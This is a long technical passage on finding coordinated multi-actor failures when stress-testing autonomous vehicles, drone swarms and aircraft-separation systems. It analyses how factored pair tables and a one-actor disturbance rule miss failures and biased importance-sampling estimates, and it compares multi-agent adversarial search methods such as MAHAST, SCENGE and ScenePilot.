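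- exactly one car disturbed: 4 × 0.024 × 0.976³ = 0.0893
- two or more cars disturbed: 1 − 0.9074 − 0.0893 = 0.0033

So the rule forbids what would happen in about 0.33% of steps. The safe five-car run in the study lasts 39 steps, and the chance that a run of that length contains at least one forbidden step is 1 − 0.99665³⁹, or about 12%.

The excluded runs make up 12% of all runs, but they could contain a very different share of the failures. In about seven out of ten cases where two cars are disturbed together, both disturbances are medium speed changes, which alter each car's speed by only 0.27 m/s. Most of those runs are probably harmless. But if the ego handles any single disturbance well, most of its failures could be in the excluded runs. The 12% is also an upper limit on the failure probability that the rule can hide, but it rules out very little because it is over a hundred times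 the study's Monte Carlo failure rate of 0.0011.

The study's baselines could not have exposed the loss, because they seem to have followed the same rule. If uniform sampling had disturbed all four cars independently, the log-likelihood of its crashes would average about −21 per step, four times the −5.27 for one car. The published figure is −7.4. (This assumes that the figures are averages per step, as they appear to be.)

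The search can still disturb different actors at different steps, which often has nearly the same effect as disturbing them simultaneously. A major speedup adds 0.54 m/s, so delaying it by one step leaves the car only about 10 centimetres further back. A false turn signal stays on until another disturbance switches it off, so two cars can both be signalling falsely even if they started at different steps. If a failure needs one disturbance to each of two cars, each at any step in a ten-step window, 10 of the 100 possible timings are simultaneous. The rule against simultaneous disturbances removes a tenth of this failure's probability, and the search can still find the rest.

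The one-actor rule restricts sustained manoeuvres more. For two cars to accelerate hard together for 1.8 seconds, each needs a major speedup at all ten steps. Under the rule they have to share the ten steps, so each gains 2.7 m/s instead of 5.4. The study treats disturbances as independent, which gives 20 major speedups a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, so missing this case makes a negligible difference. But real drivers may speed up together because both want to get through before a light changes. If the disturbance model included this kind of dependence, the failures missed under the rule would matter much more.

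### A squeeze that no pair can show

Even without the one-actor rule, the pair tables can miss a failure. In an invented scene, the ego drives in the middle lane of three, with car A alongside on the left and car B on the right. At one step, A starts to drift into the ego's lane with probability 0.01. At the next step, B does the same with probability 0.01, whatever A has done. The ego can avoid A by moving right or B by moving left, but can't avoid both, so the true failure probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

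When the tester simulates the ego with A alone, the right lane is empty and the ego always escapes, so v_A = 0. With B alone, the left lane is empty, so v_B = 0. Neither table contains an error. All five fusion rules then give the full scene a value of 0:

| Fusion rule | Calculation | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Independent failures | 1 − (1 × 1) | 0 | 0.0001 |
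| Maximum | larger of 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Mean | (0 + 0) / 2 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Minimum | smaller of 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

A better rule for combining the pair values would not help, because both values are 0 just after both cars have started to drift and also when neither has. Any function of the pair values alone returns the same number in both situations.

With exact values, the search would pick A's drift and then B's drift in every run, since no other sequence ends in failure. With the fused values, every product p(x | s) · v(s′) is 0, so the search cannot normalize the products into sampling probabilities. If the tester falls back on ordinary probabilities, the squeeze appears once in 10,000 runs. The tables reach the correct value of 1 once A is so close that the ego could not escape even on an empty road, but by then both cars have drifted and the search has no useful choice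 left.

Under A2T, the learned weighting that the driving study used, the estimate becomes

ṽ(s) = w₀(s) · v_base(s) + w_A(s) · 0 + w_B(s) · 0 = w₀(s) · v_base(s).

Only the base network can signal the danger, and it has to learn to do so from rollouts. Before training, its output is likely to be similar for all of these states, which leaves A and B at roughly their ordinary probabilities. A batch of 1,000 rollouts then has about a 10% chance of containing a squeeze, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 rollouts. Until a squeeze occurs, every return is 0 and training pushes the estimate down. The function that maps the network's output to the range between 0 and 1 is almost flat where its value is near 0, with a slope of about 0.0001 where its value is 0.0001, so the first squeeze changes the estimate very little.

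If the scene also contains an easier failure, the search under-samples the squeeze instead of excluding it. Suppose a third car, C, waits further down the road and hits the ego in 1% of runs. The squeeze then accounts for about 1% of all failures, so an exact search would produce about 100 squeezes in 10,000 runs. A search guided by the pair tables steers towards the collision with C. The drifts of A and B don't change v_C, so the search leaves their probabilities unchanged and produces about one squeeze in 10,000 runs. Nearly every run still ends in a crash, so the tester has no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

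### An estimate with no warning

An importance-sampling estimate of the overall failure probability weights each failing run by p(τ) / q(τ), where q(τ) is the run's probability under the search. Its expected value is

Σ q(τ) · p(τ) / q(τ) = Σ p(τ),

where both sums cover only the failing runs that the search can produce. If the search excludes some failures, their probability is missing from the sum, and the expected estimate is v − v_excluded.

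The variance doesn't reveal the missing failures, because the tester calculates it from the weights of the sampled runs, and excluded runs are never sampled. Suppose A and B drift in the same step, so that the one-actor rule excludes the squeeze, and the risk from C is reduced to 0.0001. The true failure probability is then about 0.0002. With an exact table for C, every sampled run fails and has a weight of about 0.0001. The estimate is therefore about 0.0001, half the true probability, with a standard error close to zero, and a million more runs would not correct it.

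Under-sampled failures eventually affect the variance. In the earlier version, where C hits the ego in 1% of runs, an ordinary crash has a weight of about 0.01. The squeeze is as rare under the search as in ordinary traffic, so its weight is about 1. If one squeeze appears in 10,000 runs, the estimate rises from 0.0100 to 0.0101 and the standard error rises from almost zero to 0.0001. But 1,000 runs have about a 90% chance of containing no squeeze, and then the standard error is as misleadingly small as it is for an excluded failure.

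### What a pair leaves out

The squeeze is a case of blocked escape, where one actor occupies the space that the ego needs to avoid another. In a more common version, B drives alongside as usual and A's drift alone causes the collision, and the risk is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. This isn't strictly a coordinated failure, because one actor's disturbance is enough in the full scene. The pair tables still miss it, because the simulation with A doesn't contain B.

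The ego can also expose itself to one actor by reacting to another. For example, a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of an ego travelling at 14 m/s. The ego brakes at 7 m/s² and stops in 14 metres. A truck is following 14 metres behind at the same speed. Its driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², so the truck needs 38.5 metres to stop but has only 28. As in the earlier scene where the ego stopped for one car in front of another, simulating the ego with either actor alone doesn't produce the crash. If the truck usually keeps 28 metres back, it has 42 metres to stop in and the scene is safe. A crash then requires both that the pedestrian steps out and that the truck has already moved closer, which makes it a true coordinated failure.

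In a third group of cases, a disturbance reaches the ego through another actor. For example, a car in the next lane brakes, and the car behind it swerves and hits the ego. Each pair of the ego and one other car leaves out either the car that swerves or the car it swerves to avoid.

Drone swarms provide a documented example. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulate an attacker who sends false satellite signals to one drone so that it misjudges its position. Each drone in the swarm balances three goals: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying in formation. In their five-drone example, drone 5 is about to pass an obstacle on the right when the attack pushes drone 4 off course. As the gap between them grows, the formation rule pulls drone 5 towards drone 4. This pull is stronger than the avoidance rule's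 push away from the obstacle, so drone 5 crashes into it without drone 4 colliding with anything.

The attack worked with position errors of 5 and 10 metres. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2022) had earlier observed that a 5-metre error is within the normal range for GPS sensors on commercial drones. Without an attack, their swarms had no crashes, and the drones that later became victims passed 1 to 5 metres from the obstacle. An ordinary sensor fault might therefore have the same effect as the attack.

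*SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) looks for these cases by fuzzing, which means running a system on many varied inputs and watching for failures. It ranks pairs of drones by how strongly one influences the other, then adjusts the attack step by step to bring the victim closer to a collision. It succeeded 48.8% of the time on average on one popular control algorithm and found nothing on another. A newer version by the same researchers first tries a short attack and a long one. If the victim passes the obstacle on different sides in the two runs, some duration in between will probably cause a crash, and the tool searches for it by repeatedly halving the range. This version succeeded 60.2% of the time on one algorithm and 86.5% on the other, and did better with larger swarms.

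Disturbing one drone is enough to cause these failures, so they aren't coordinated in the strict sense. But they show that the drone that crashes can be different from the one that was disturbed. A simulation of only drone 5 and the object it might hit leaves out the cause. Simulating drones 4 and 5 with the obstacle might reproduce the crash, but it would leave out the pull from the other three drones. The fuzzing tools also work through pairs of drones, but they run the whole swarm each time, so they include these influences.

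One actor can also hide another. Suppose an ego at 14 m/s needs 21 metres to react and stop, and a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. Removing either actor prevents the collision, because without the van the ego detects the pedestrian early enough to slow down, and without the pedestrian it drives past the van. The driving study could not have produced a failure like this, even with every joint disturbance allowed, because its ego uses the position, speed and turn signal of every car in the scene.

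Finally, some failures occur only under the load that many actors create. An ego that tracks only its eight nearest neighbours may work perfectly until a ninth road user arrives, so tests with up to eight actors would not reveal the problem. Sometimes the threshold is lower, as in the ACAS X tests by Lee and colleagues, where contradictory messages appeared with only three aircraft.

### Would training on the whole scene help?

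The pair tables miss the squeeze because the tester solves each pair in isolation. A tester could instead keep one term per actor but fit all the terms together, using data from runs in which every actor is present. The result would still be a sum of separate terms, but it would contain different information from the pair tables.

Most of what researchers know about such functions comes from cooperative learning, in which a team of agents chooses a joint action to earn a shared reward. The actors in a failure search are like a team whose reward is the ego's failure. The experiments below did not search for failures, so they are evidence about what a sum of terms can represent, but not about how many crashes a tester would find.

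Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive the best additive fit, the sum of one term per agent with the smallest average squared error. If the training data contain every combination of actions and the agents choose independently, the fit gives a joint action the score

E[y | a₁] + … + E[y | aₙ] − (n − 1) · E[y].

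Here y is the reward, E[y] is its average over all the data, and E[y | aᵢ] is its average over the cases in which agent i takes action aᵢ.

Suppose two actors each act with probability 0.5 in the training data, and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a failure requires both to act, E[y] is 0.25, and the average of y is 0.5 when a given actor acts and 0 when it doesn't. The score for both acting is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. In the table's other case, a failure requires exactly one actor to act, perhaps because two speeding cars would make the ego switch to a cautious mode. All the scores follow from the formula or from solving each pair alone.

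| Who acts | Both needed: truth | Both needed: isolated pairs | Both needed: additive fit | Exactly one needed: truth | Exactly one needed: isolated pairs | Exactly one needed: additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only one | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the failure needs both actors, the additive fit ranks the right joint action highest, while the isolated pairs give no signal. A search that always takes the highest score would find the failure at once, but one that samples in proportion to probability times score does less well. If each actor ordinarily acts with probability 0.01, and the search sets the negative score to zero, both actors act in about 1.5% of runs. That is 150 times the ordinary rate of 0.01%, but in more than 98% of runs only one actor acts, which can't cause this failure.

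Training on joint data does not always improve the search. When the failure needs exactly one actor to act, the isolated pairs work better than the additive fit. They overrate the case in which both act, but that case is so rare that about 99% of sampled runs would still contain a single disturbance and fail. The additive fit is 0.5 everywhere, so the search keeps sampling at ordinary probabilities, and only about 2% of runs fail.

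The flat result depends on the training data. If each actor acts with probability 0.01 in the data, the same formula gives 0.0002 when neither acts, 0.98 when one does and 1.96 when both do. The fit is then accurate except in the rarest case, when both act. Wang and colleagues also show that repeated additive fitting on uniformly random data can make the values grow without limit, while data collected close to the agents' current best policy allow a stable solution. Their proofs concern updates that take a maximum over actions, so they don't directly cover a failure search that averages over disturbances.

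### Six agents in one-shot games

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested these limits in games that end after six agents each choose one action. They trained neural networks on 100,000 random joint actions per game and repeated each test ten times. Some networks added up one term per agent, some added up one term for each of the 15 pairs of agents, and some learned a separate value for every joint action.

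Their games reward different kinds of coordination:

- In Dispersion, the agents should split evenly between two actions.
- In the Platonia dilemma, exactly one agent should send a telegram.
- In Climb, all six should choose the same risky action, which earns nothing if only some of them do.
- In Penalty, all six should choose the same one of two good actions, because mixing the two is punished.
- In Aloha, radio stations on a grid should transmit without interfering with their neighbours.

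The table gives the average reward lost by choosing the joint action that the trained network scored highest.

| Game | Best possible reward | Loss, one term per agent | Loss, one term per pair of agents | Loss, value for every joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Platonia | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Climb | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Penalty | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Aloha | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

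A pair table in factored search covers the ego and one actor, so it corresponds to one term per agent, not one term per pair of agents. A term for each pair of agents would correspond to simulating the ego with two actors at a time.

With one term per agent, the networks did not reliably find the best joint action in any of these five games. They did much better at a firefighting game in which only agents near the same house affect one another's rewards, identifying about 700 of the 779 best joint actions. With terms for pairs of agents, they found all 779. So a sum of single-agent terms can work when interactions are local and mild, but it works badly when the value of an agent's action depends heavily on what all the others do.

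Platonia is a six-agent version of the failure that needs exactly one actor. According to the formula from Wang and colleagues, the best additive fit predicts a reward of 2.81 when nobody sends a telegram and 2.06 when exactly one agent does. The true rewards are 0 and 6. In a failure search, an adversary maximising these scores would disturb nobody. Using terms for groups of three agents also failed on Platonia, and Castellini and colleagues concluded that no scalable method available at the time could handle it.

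Climb is closer to the squeeze, since the best reward needs every agent. The formula scores the best joint action at −1.21, but its true reward is 6. The squared error is therefore 52.0, close to the 52.3 that Castellini and colleagues measured. The additive fit correctly ranked a failure that needed both actors, but Climb adds a competing reward of 3, which the team earns if nobody chooses the risky action. The same competition arises in a failure search if the scene also contains easier failures that the coordinated disturbances would prevent.

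Larger groups didn't always help with Climb. A network with terms for all pairs of agents found the best joint action, but one with terms for all groups of three gave it a large negative value. Castellini and colleagues suggest that training made the estimate for this one joint action worse in order to reduce the error on the other 728. Rare coordinated failures are vulnerable to the same trade-off, because large errors on them can have little effect on a network's average error.

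### A wrong value at an earlier step

In a longer task, ranking the final joint action correctly may not be enough. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) demonstrate this in *QMIX* with a two-step game for two agents. At the first step, agent 1 alone chooses which of two games they play next. In one, the reward is always 7. In the other, it is 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does.

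One experiment compared an additive method with QMIX, which can combine the agents' values in any way, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the total. Both methods trained on fully random play, so both saw examples of the best joint action.

| Second game | True reward | Additive method | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |
| Only one chooses B | 1 | about 2.3 | 1.00 |
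| Neither chooses B | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |

The additive method ranked the outcomes of the second game correctly. But it valued the best one at 6.51, below the 7 available in the safe game, so agent 1 chose the safe game and the team received 7. QMIX learned the correct values and received 8. A failure search could make the same mistake if it undervalues a coordinated failure that needs several steps of preparation. It would then choose an easier failure at the start and never reach the state where it could identify the right joint disturbance.

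QMIX can't exactly represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment, such as one where a failure needs exactly one actor. Even so, a longer version of the work, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), found that QMIX estimated the highest reward in randomly generated games much more accurately than the additive method did.

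The base network in the driving study takes the state of every car as input, so these limits on combining separate terms don't apply to it. It could in principle learn the squeeze if the rollouts contained enough examples.

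## How can a tester recover coordinated failures?

The one-actor rule excludes some coordinated failures, and others don't show up in the pair tables. Relaxing the rule takes little extra work, but it doesn't add the missing failures to the tables. Most published methods that search with several actors train or optimise them in the full scene instead of using such tables.

### Two actors per step

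Corso and colleagues could have let the search disturb up to two cars in the same step instead of one. With four actors and six possible disturbances for each, there is one option that disturbs nobody and 4 × 6 = 24 that disturb one actor. Four actors form six pairs, so another 6 × 6² = 216 options disturb two, for a total of 241. The table extends the count to larger groups. It also gives the share of 39-step runs that each limit leaves out, calculated from the study's disturbance probabilities on the assumption that disturbances are independent.

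| Most actors disturbed per step | Joint disturbances | Runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 12% |
| 2 | 241 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1,105 | 0.001% |
| 4 | 2,401 | none |

Letting the search disturb up to two actors at once recovers nearly all the missing runs with a tenth of the full set of options. The search still has to simulate one step for every joint disturbance before it can choose among them. Over 39 steps, that makes 975 one-step simulations per run with one actor at a time, 9,399 with up to two and 93,639 with no limit. At a thousand simulated steps per second, a run would take about one second, nine seconds or a minute and a half, respectively.

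The limit of two disturbed cars works less well as the number of cars grows. With eight cars, it allows 1,057 of the 5.8 million joint disturbances but leaves out 2.7% of runs. If a patch of ice can make three cars brake together, the disturbances aren't independent and the share of runs left out is larger.

A new rule can recover failures without making them common. In the squeeze, two cars close in on the ego from opposite sides. If this requires both cars to drift in the same step, the new rule allows it. But both pair values are still zero, so a search guided by the pair tables produces the squeeze only about once in 10,000 runs, which is its ordinary rate.

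### Tables for the ego and two actors

To steer towards the squeeze, the tester needs a value for each joint state of the ego and both cars. The driving study's grid has 900³, or 729 million, such states, and a table of them takes 5.8 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. With 49 joint disturbances to try in each state, a sweep needs about 36 billion one-step simulations. At a million steps per second, that would take ten hours, compared with six seconds for a pair table. Four actors form six groups of the ego and two actors, and sweeping all six tables would take two and a half days. Eight actors form 28 groups, which would take nearly 12 days. A tester can save much of this time by solving only the groups in which both actors could reach the ego at about the same time.

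The tables for two actors also need a new fusion rule. Adding them up would count every single-actor failure several times, because each actor belongs to several groups. A natural alternative is to start with the sum of the pair values and add only what each group of two reveals beyond them:

v ≈ Σᵢ vᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ (vᵢⱼ − vᵢ − vⱼ),

where vᵢⱼ is the failure probability with only actors i and j present. In the squeeze scene with the third car, C, which hits the ego in 1% of runs, the first sum is 0.01. The group of A and B adds 0.0001 − 0 − 0, and the other two groups add nothing. The estimate is 0.0101, almost exactly right.

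The formula gives a wrong estimate when several cars have the same protective effect. Suppose that car 2 hits the ego in 30% of runs when no other cars are present, and that either of two other cars would make the ego wait until car 2 has passed. The pair values add up to 0.3, and each protective car contributes −0.3, so the estimate is −0.3, while the true probability is 0. A tester would have to replace negative totals with small positive values or learn a correction from full rollouts. No published failure search has compared either the formula or this use of larger tables with pair tables.

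The best-known evidence on how large the groups need to be comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that failures in several kinds of software came from combinations of at most six conditions. They argue that if no fault needs more than n parameters, testing every combination of n parameters is effectively as good as testing everything. They restrict this claim to software whose parameters have few possible values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events.

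The finding about software failures is only an analogy for traffic, because traffic depends heavily on sequences of events. One actor can also involve many parameters, since a car that speeds up for ten steps uses ten settings. Reports of software failures cover only the failures that somebody noticed and explained, which may favour simple ones. The finding is a reason to try two actors before three, but we can't use it to predict what share of traffic failures two actors would cover.

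### Keeping a share of ordinary runs

A tester can also leave the tables alone and mix some ordinary simulation into the search. Before each run, the tester uses the guided search with probability 0.9 and the original disturbance model with probability 0.1. The proposal for a whole run is then

q_mix(τ) = 0.9 · q(τ) + 0.1 · p(τ).

Every failure that can happen in ordinary operation now has a positive probability of being sampled, so the importance-sampling estimate is unbiased. No weight p(τ) / q_mix(τ) can exceed 10. The ordinary runs must not follow the one-actor rule, or they would exclude the same failures as the guided runs.

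An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single test. A failure with a probability of 0.0001 comes from the ordinary share only about once in 100,000 runs, and a tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Suppose that the guided search excludes a squeeze of this probability and that collisions with C add another 0.0001. Out of 100 testers who each make 1,000 runs, about 99 see no squeeze and report 0.0001, half the true total. The other one sees a squeeze with a weight of 10 and reports about 0.0101, which is 50 times too high. The average of the 100 reports is about 0.0002, the true total.

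With 100,000 runs, the mixed estimate has a standard error of about 0.0001, compared with about 0.000045 for plain Monte Carlo simulation. The mixture does worse because it makes only a tenth as many ordinary runs, and half the failure probability comes from failures that only those runs can find. Comparing the two variances shows that, when failures are rare and the guided search is otherwise exact, a mixture with 10% ordinary runs beats Monte Carlo only if the excluded failures make up less than about 10% of the total failure probability. A tester who suspects that the tables miss more than that should increase the share of ordinary runs.

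To find the squeeze rather than measure it, the tester can use the 10% share for a model with more frequent disturbances. Raising each drift probability from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the squeeze appear in 1% of those runs, or once in 1,000 runs overall. Raising the probability of every disturbance in the driving study this way would be less useful. A 39-step run with four cars would contain about 37 disturbances instead of about four, and most of its crashes would be as implausible as those from uniform sampling. Limiting the increase to a short window, such as the steps when the ego enters the junction, would add fewer disturbances.

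### Separate policies, trained together

Training can make coordinated disturbances common without a table for every group. In the simplest arrangement, each actor still makes its own decisions but learns in a simulation where all the others are present. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) does this with a framework called MAHAST. The system under test is a neural network that gives aircraft speed instructions to keep them apart. In each episode, 30 aircraft fly through a simulated sector with two crossing routes. A few are adversaries, and the system controls the rest.

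Every 12 seconds, each adversary chooses to slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, based on its own state and those of the five nearest aircraft. One network learns from all the adversaries' experience, and each adversary then flies with its own copy. Five adversaries have 3⁵ = 243 joint actions, but each copy chooses among only three, so the computation per decision step grows in proportion to the number of adversaries. All of them can act in the same step, so the search can include the coordinated failures that the one-actor rule excluded.

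Guo and colleagues compare the trained adversaries with ones that choose at random. The table gives the number of aircraft per episode that came into conflict with another aircraft, averaged over 200 episodes. The last two columns count only conflicts between an adversary and an aircraft under the system's control.

| Adversaries | All, trained | All, random | Adversary and system, trained | Adversary and system, random |
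|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 1.84 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 3.52 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 4.97 | 4.53 |

Training helps a lot when there are one or two adversaries and hardly at all when there are five. An adversary leaves the simulation after its first conflict, so the last two columns also give a rough success rate. If each conflict involves one adversary and one other aircraft, a trained adversary succeeds 92% of the time when alone, 88% with one partner and 50% with four. A random adversary succeeds about half the time in all three settings.

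The weak result with five trained adversaries may be due to chance in training. In another test, Guo and colleagues added one aircraft that kept a constant speed and could not receive information from its neighbours. Five trained adversaries produced 9.11 failed aircraft per episode in that test, compared with 5.56 for random ones. The extra aircraft is unlikely to explain the rise from 5.30 to 9.11. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary.

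None of these figures measures coordinated failures. The closest evidence is the number of conflicts between two aircraft that both follow the system, which the adversaries can cause only indirectly. In nine of 12 tests with communication loss, trained adversaries produced more of these conflicts than random ones did. Guo and colleagues attribute this to cooperation learned through central training. However, the increase was similar in a test with a single adversary (0.27 against 0.11), which had no other adversary to cooperate with.

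The reward may also discourage cooperation. An adversary receives a reward of 1 for coming within three nautical miles of its nearest neighbour, a smaller reward between three and ten miles, and nothing beyond that. It receives the same reward for approaching another adversary as for approaching an aircraft under test. If it pushes two distant aircraft into each other, it receives nothing. The reward also doesn't depend on how probable the actions are in normal flight, so it doesn't steer the search toward plausible failures.

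### Crediting each actor

Rewarding actors for causing the failure would avoid the problem with proximity, but somebody has to decide which actors caused it. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an adversarial car 1 if only the ego crashes, 0.5 if both crash and −1 if only the adversary crashes. This encourages a single adversary to cause a crash without being part of it. With several adversaries, the same rule would give 1 to a car that did nothing to cause the crash and 0.5 to the one that hit the ego. Srinivasan and colleagues identify this allocation of rewards as a problem and leave training several adversaries to future work.

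An earlier method, from *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019), identifies the actors that contributed to a failure, then divides the reward according to their contributions. It measures each actor's contribution by how close the actor was to the vehicle under test. This works for a squeeze, where both cars are close. It works less well when the vehicle brakes for a distant pedestrian and a truck hits it from behind, because the truck would get most of the reward even though the pedestrian started the sequence.

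*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses counterfactual credit, which compares what happened with what would have happened if an attacker had driven normally. Its training method labels each surrounding car as an attacker or background traffic, and can switch that label to make the comparison. This avoids evaluating every combination of the cars' actions.

If two cars would each have caused a crash alone, removing one actor at a time gives both a credit of 0, because removing either changes nothing, and neither learns. In a squeeze, removing either car prevents the crash, so each gets 1. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an actor's effect over every order in which the actors could join, gives each car 0.5 in both cases. But calculating it requires the outcome for every combination of actors, which means 16 outcomes for four actors and 1,024 for ten.

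The same kind of replay could show how many of the driving study's crashes needed disturbances from more than one car, which the study left open. Because the simulator is deterministic, a tester can replay each crash once per actor, keeping only that actor's disturbances. If the crash disappears in all four replays, no single actor's disturbances were enough to cause it. For the roughly 2,200 five-car crashes behind the published failure rate, this would take about 8,800 short runs, far fewer than preparing the tables took.

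### A threat with supporting actors

A tester can also choose one threatening actor first and then use others to make the threat worse. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a system that does this, SCENGE, in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*. A language model first uses traffic rules, driving-test questions and common types of crash to generate a single threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck.

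SCENGE then adds ten background vehicles and records their normal paths. It scores each vehicle by how closely its movement relates to the ego and the threat, picks the top four, and adjusts 60% of each path around the most relevant moment. This moves the vehicles closer to the ego or places them between the ego and the threat, while keeping their motion smooth. The changes produce the blocked escapes and hidden actors that pair tables miss.

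With 11 actors, fixing one as the threat and trying each of the others as a supporter takes ten searches, while trying every pair takes 55. But a tester who selects the threat by how often it causes a crash alone would miss the squeeze, because neither car would qualify. SCENGE can avoid this because its language model may propose a threat that the ego would normally escape. If it proposes A's drift, a supporting car may then block the escape on the other side.

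In the version that Liu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, SCENGE caused collisions in 82.0% of runs on average, compared with 75.1% for ChatScene, the best competing method. The test covered eight traffic situations and three driving policies. The number of supporting cars made only a modest difference:

| Supporting cars adjusted | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% |
| 4 | 82.0% |
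| 6 | 78.1% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that six cars interfere with one another and make the ego vehicle drive more cautiously. The difference between the rates for two and four cars is too small to show which number is better. If each rate came from 800 independent runs, the standard error of the difference would be about two percentage points. Liu and colleagues don't report a result without supporting cars, so a tester can't tell from this experiment how much the supporting cars add.

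A separate test on LMDrive, a driving system based on a language model, comes closer. Its average driving score was 87.7 on ordinary routes, 83.7 with one adversary and 80.4 when supporting cars were added. The last drop, 3.3 points, is smaller than the reported spread of either score (4.7 and 5.5) and may come partly from the extra traffic. Running the same scene with ten unadjusted background cars would separate the effect of the extra traffic from the effect of adjusting the cars' behavior.

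Liu and colleagues also recreated two scenes with a real vehicle on a closed road, repeating each 15 times. In 11 trials, the vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction. This is good evidence that failures involving a hidden actor matter outside a simulator, although measuring the effect of the obstruction would require trials with a visible pedestrian.

The method takes fairly little compute. Liu and colleagues report that their 2025 version uses about 0.024 GPU hours (86 seconds) per scenario, compared with 0.06 to 0.17 for three older methods. But the adjusted cars follow fixed scripts in the final run, so they can't respond if the ego brakes earlier than expected.

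*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same order to teams of cooperating agents. The method attacks one agent, then the agents that respond to help it. Teams trained to withstand separate attacks remained vulnerable to this sequence. The attacked agents belong to the team under test, so the result supports the general strategy more than any particular way of testing a car in traffic.

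### One policy for every actor

The most general remedy is to give a single policy the state of the whole scene and let it choose every actor's behaviour. Such a policy can represent the squeeze directly, because it can make B's move depend on A's, but it is hard to train. *World Models as Adversaries* describes directly optimising an unstructured set of attackers as computationally prohibitive, so its method first decides which cars should attack and in what role.

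In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define their search in this general form, with one policy producing the joint action of all the surrounding actors. They design the policy to put the ego at risk while keeping a collision physically avoidable, so that a crash indicates a weakness in the ego's driving. They report collisions in 89.3% of runs, averaged over the same eight situations and three types of driving policy that Liu and colleagues used.

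But this is weak evidence for joint control, because the dense-traffic test optimises only one primary adversarial car. When Ruan and colleagues added 30 or 50 ordinary background cars to a left-turn scene, the average collision rate rose from 89% to 91%. That increase is about as large as SCENGE's gain from adjusting four cars instead of two, even though nobody had trained the background cars to cause a failure.

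Their measure of whether a collision is avoidable would also need to change for coordinated failures. It uses the positions and speeds of the ego and one adversary, and counts a swerve as possible if the ego has enough time and grip. In the squeeze, it would count a swerve away from A as possible even though B occupies the lane the ego would enter. The search could then report an unavoidable crash as a driving error.

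Using several attackers does not guarantee a joint search either. *LLM-attacker* (2025) chooses paths for multiple adversarial vehicles from a traffic model's predictions, but assumes that the vehicles' future states are independent. It evaluates those paths against a previously recorded ego path. If the ego would brake for one attacker and collide with another as a result, the calculation can include that collision only if the braking is already in the recording.

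### The comparisons that exist

None of these experiments compares its method with factored search. For aircraft actions, MAHAST's only baseline is random adversaries. The SCENGE and ScenePilot experiments use other scenario generators as baselines, and the driving study's baselines include none of these methods. The experiments also test different systems and count different things, so a tester can't rank the methods by comparing ScenePilot's 89.3% with the driving study's 22%.

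Even ScenePilot and SCENGE may not be directly comparable. Ruan and colleagues give SCENGE a collision rate of 82.0%, and their figures for all eight situations match those of Liu and colleagues after rounding. Yet for Learning-to-Collide, an older method in both papers, they report 58.4% where Liu and colleagues report 40.1%. They may therefore have taken the SCENGE figures from the earlier paper, in which case the two methods were not run on exactly the same test.

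*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the closest match in principle, a proof comparing attacks that choose several agents' actions jointly with attacks that choose each action separately and combine them. When the agents' effects on safety interact, the joint attack is at least as effective, and it is more effective if the combined actions cause more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The squeeze meets this last condition because each drift is harmless alone. But the proof concerns the best possible attack, which a search with a limited budget may not find, and the attacked agents are part of the system itself.

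A tester could compare the methods directly in a scene with a planted squeeze of known probability. Every method would get the same number of simulation steps, including those spent on tables or training, and the tester would count squeezes instead of all crashes. If the squeeze again has a probability of 0.0001, Monte Carlo simulation needs about 30,000 runs, so a method that trains on more than that saves no runs on a single search.
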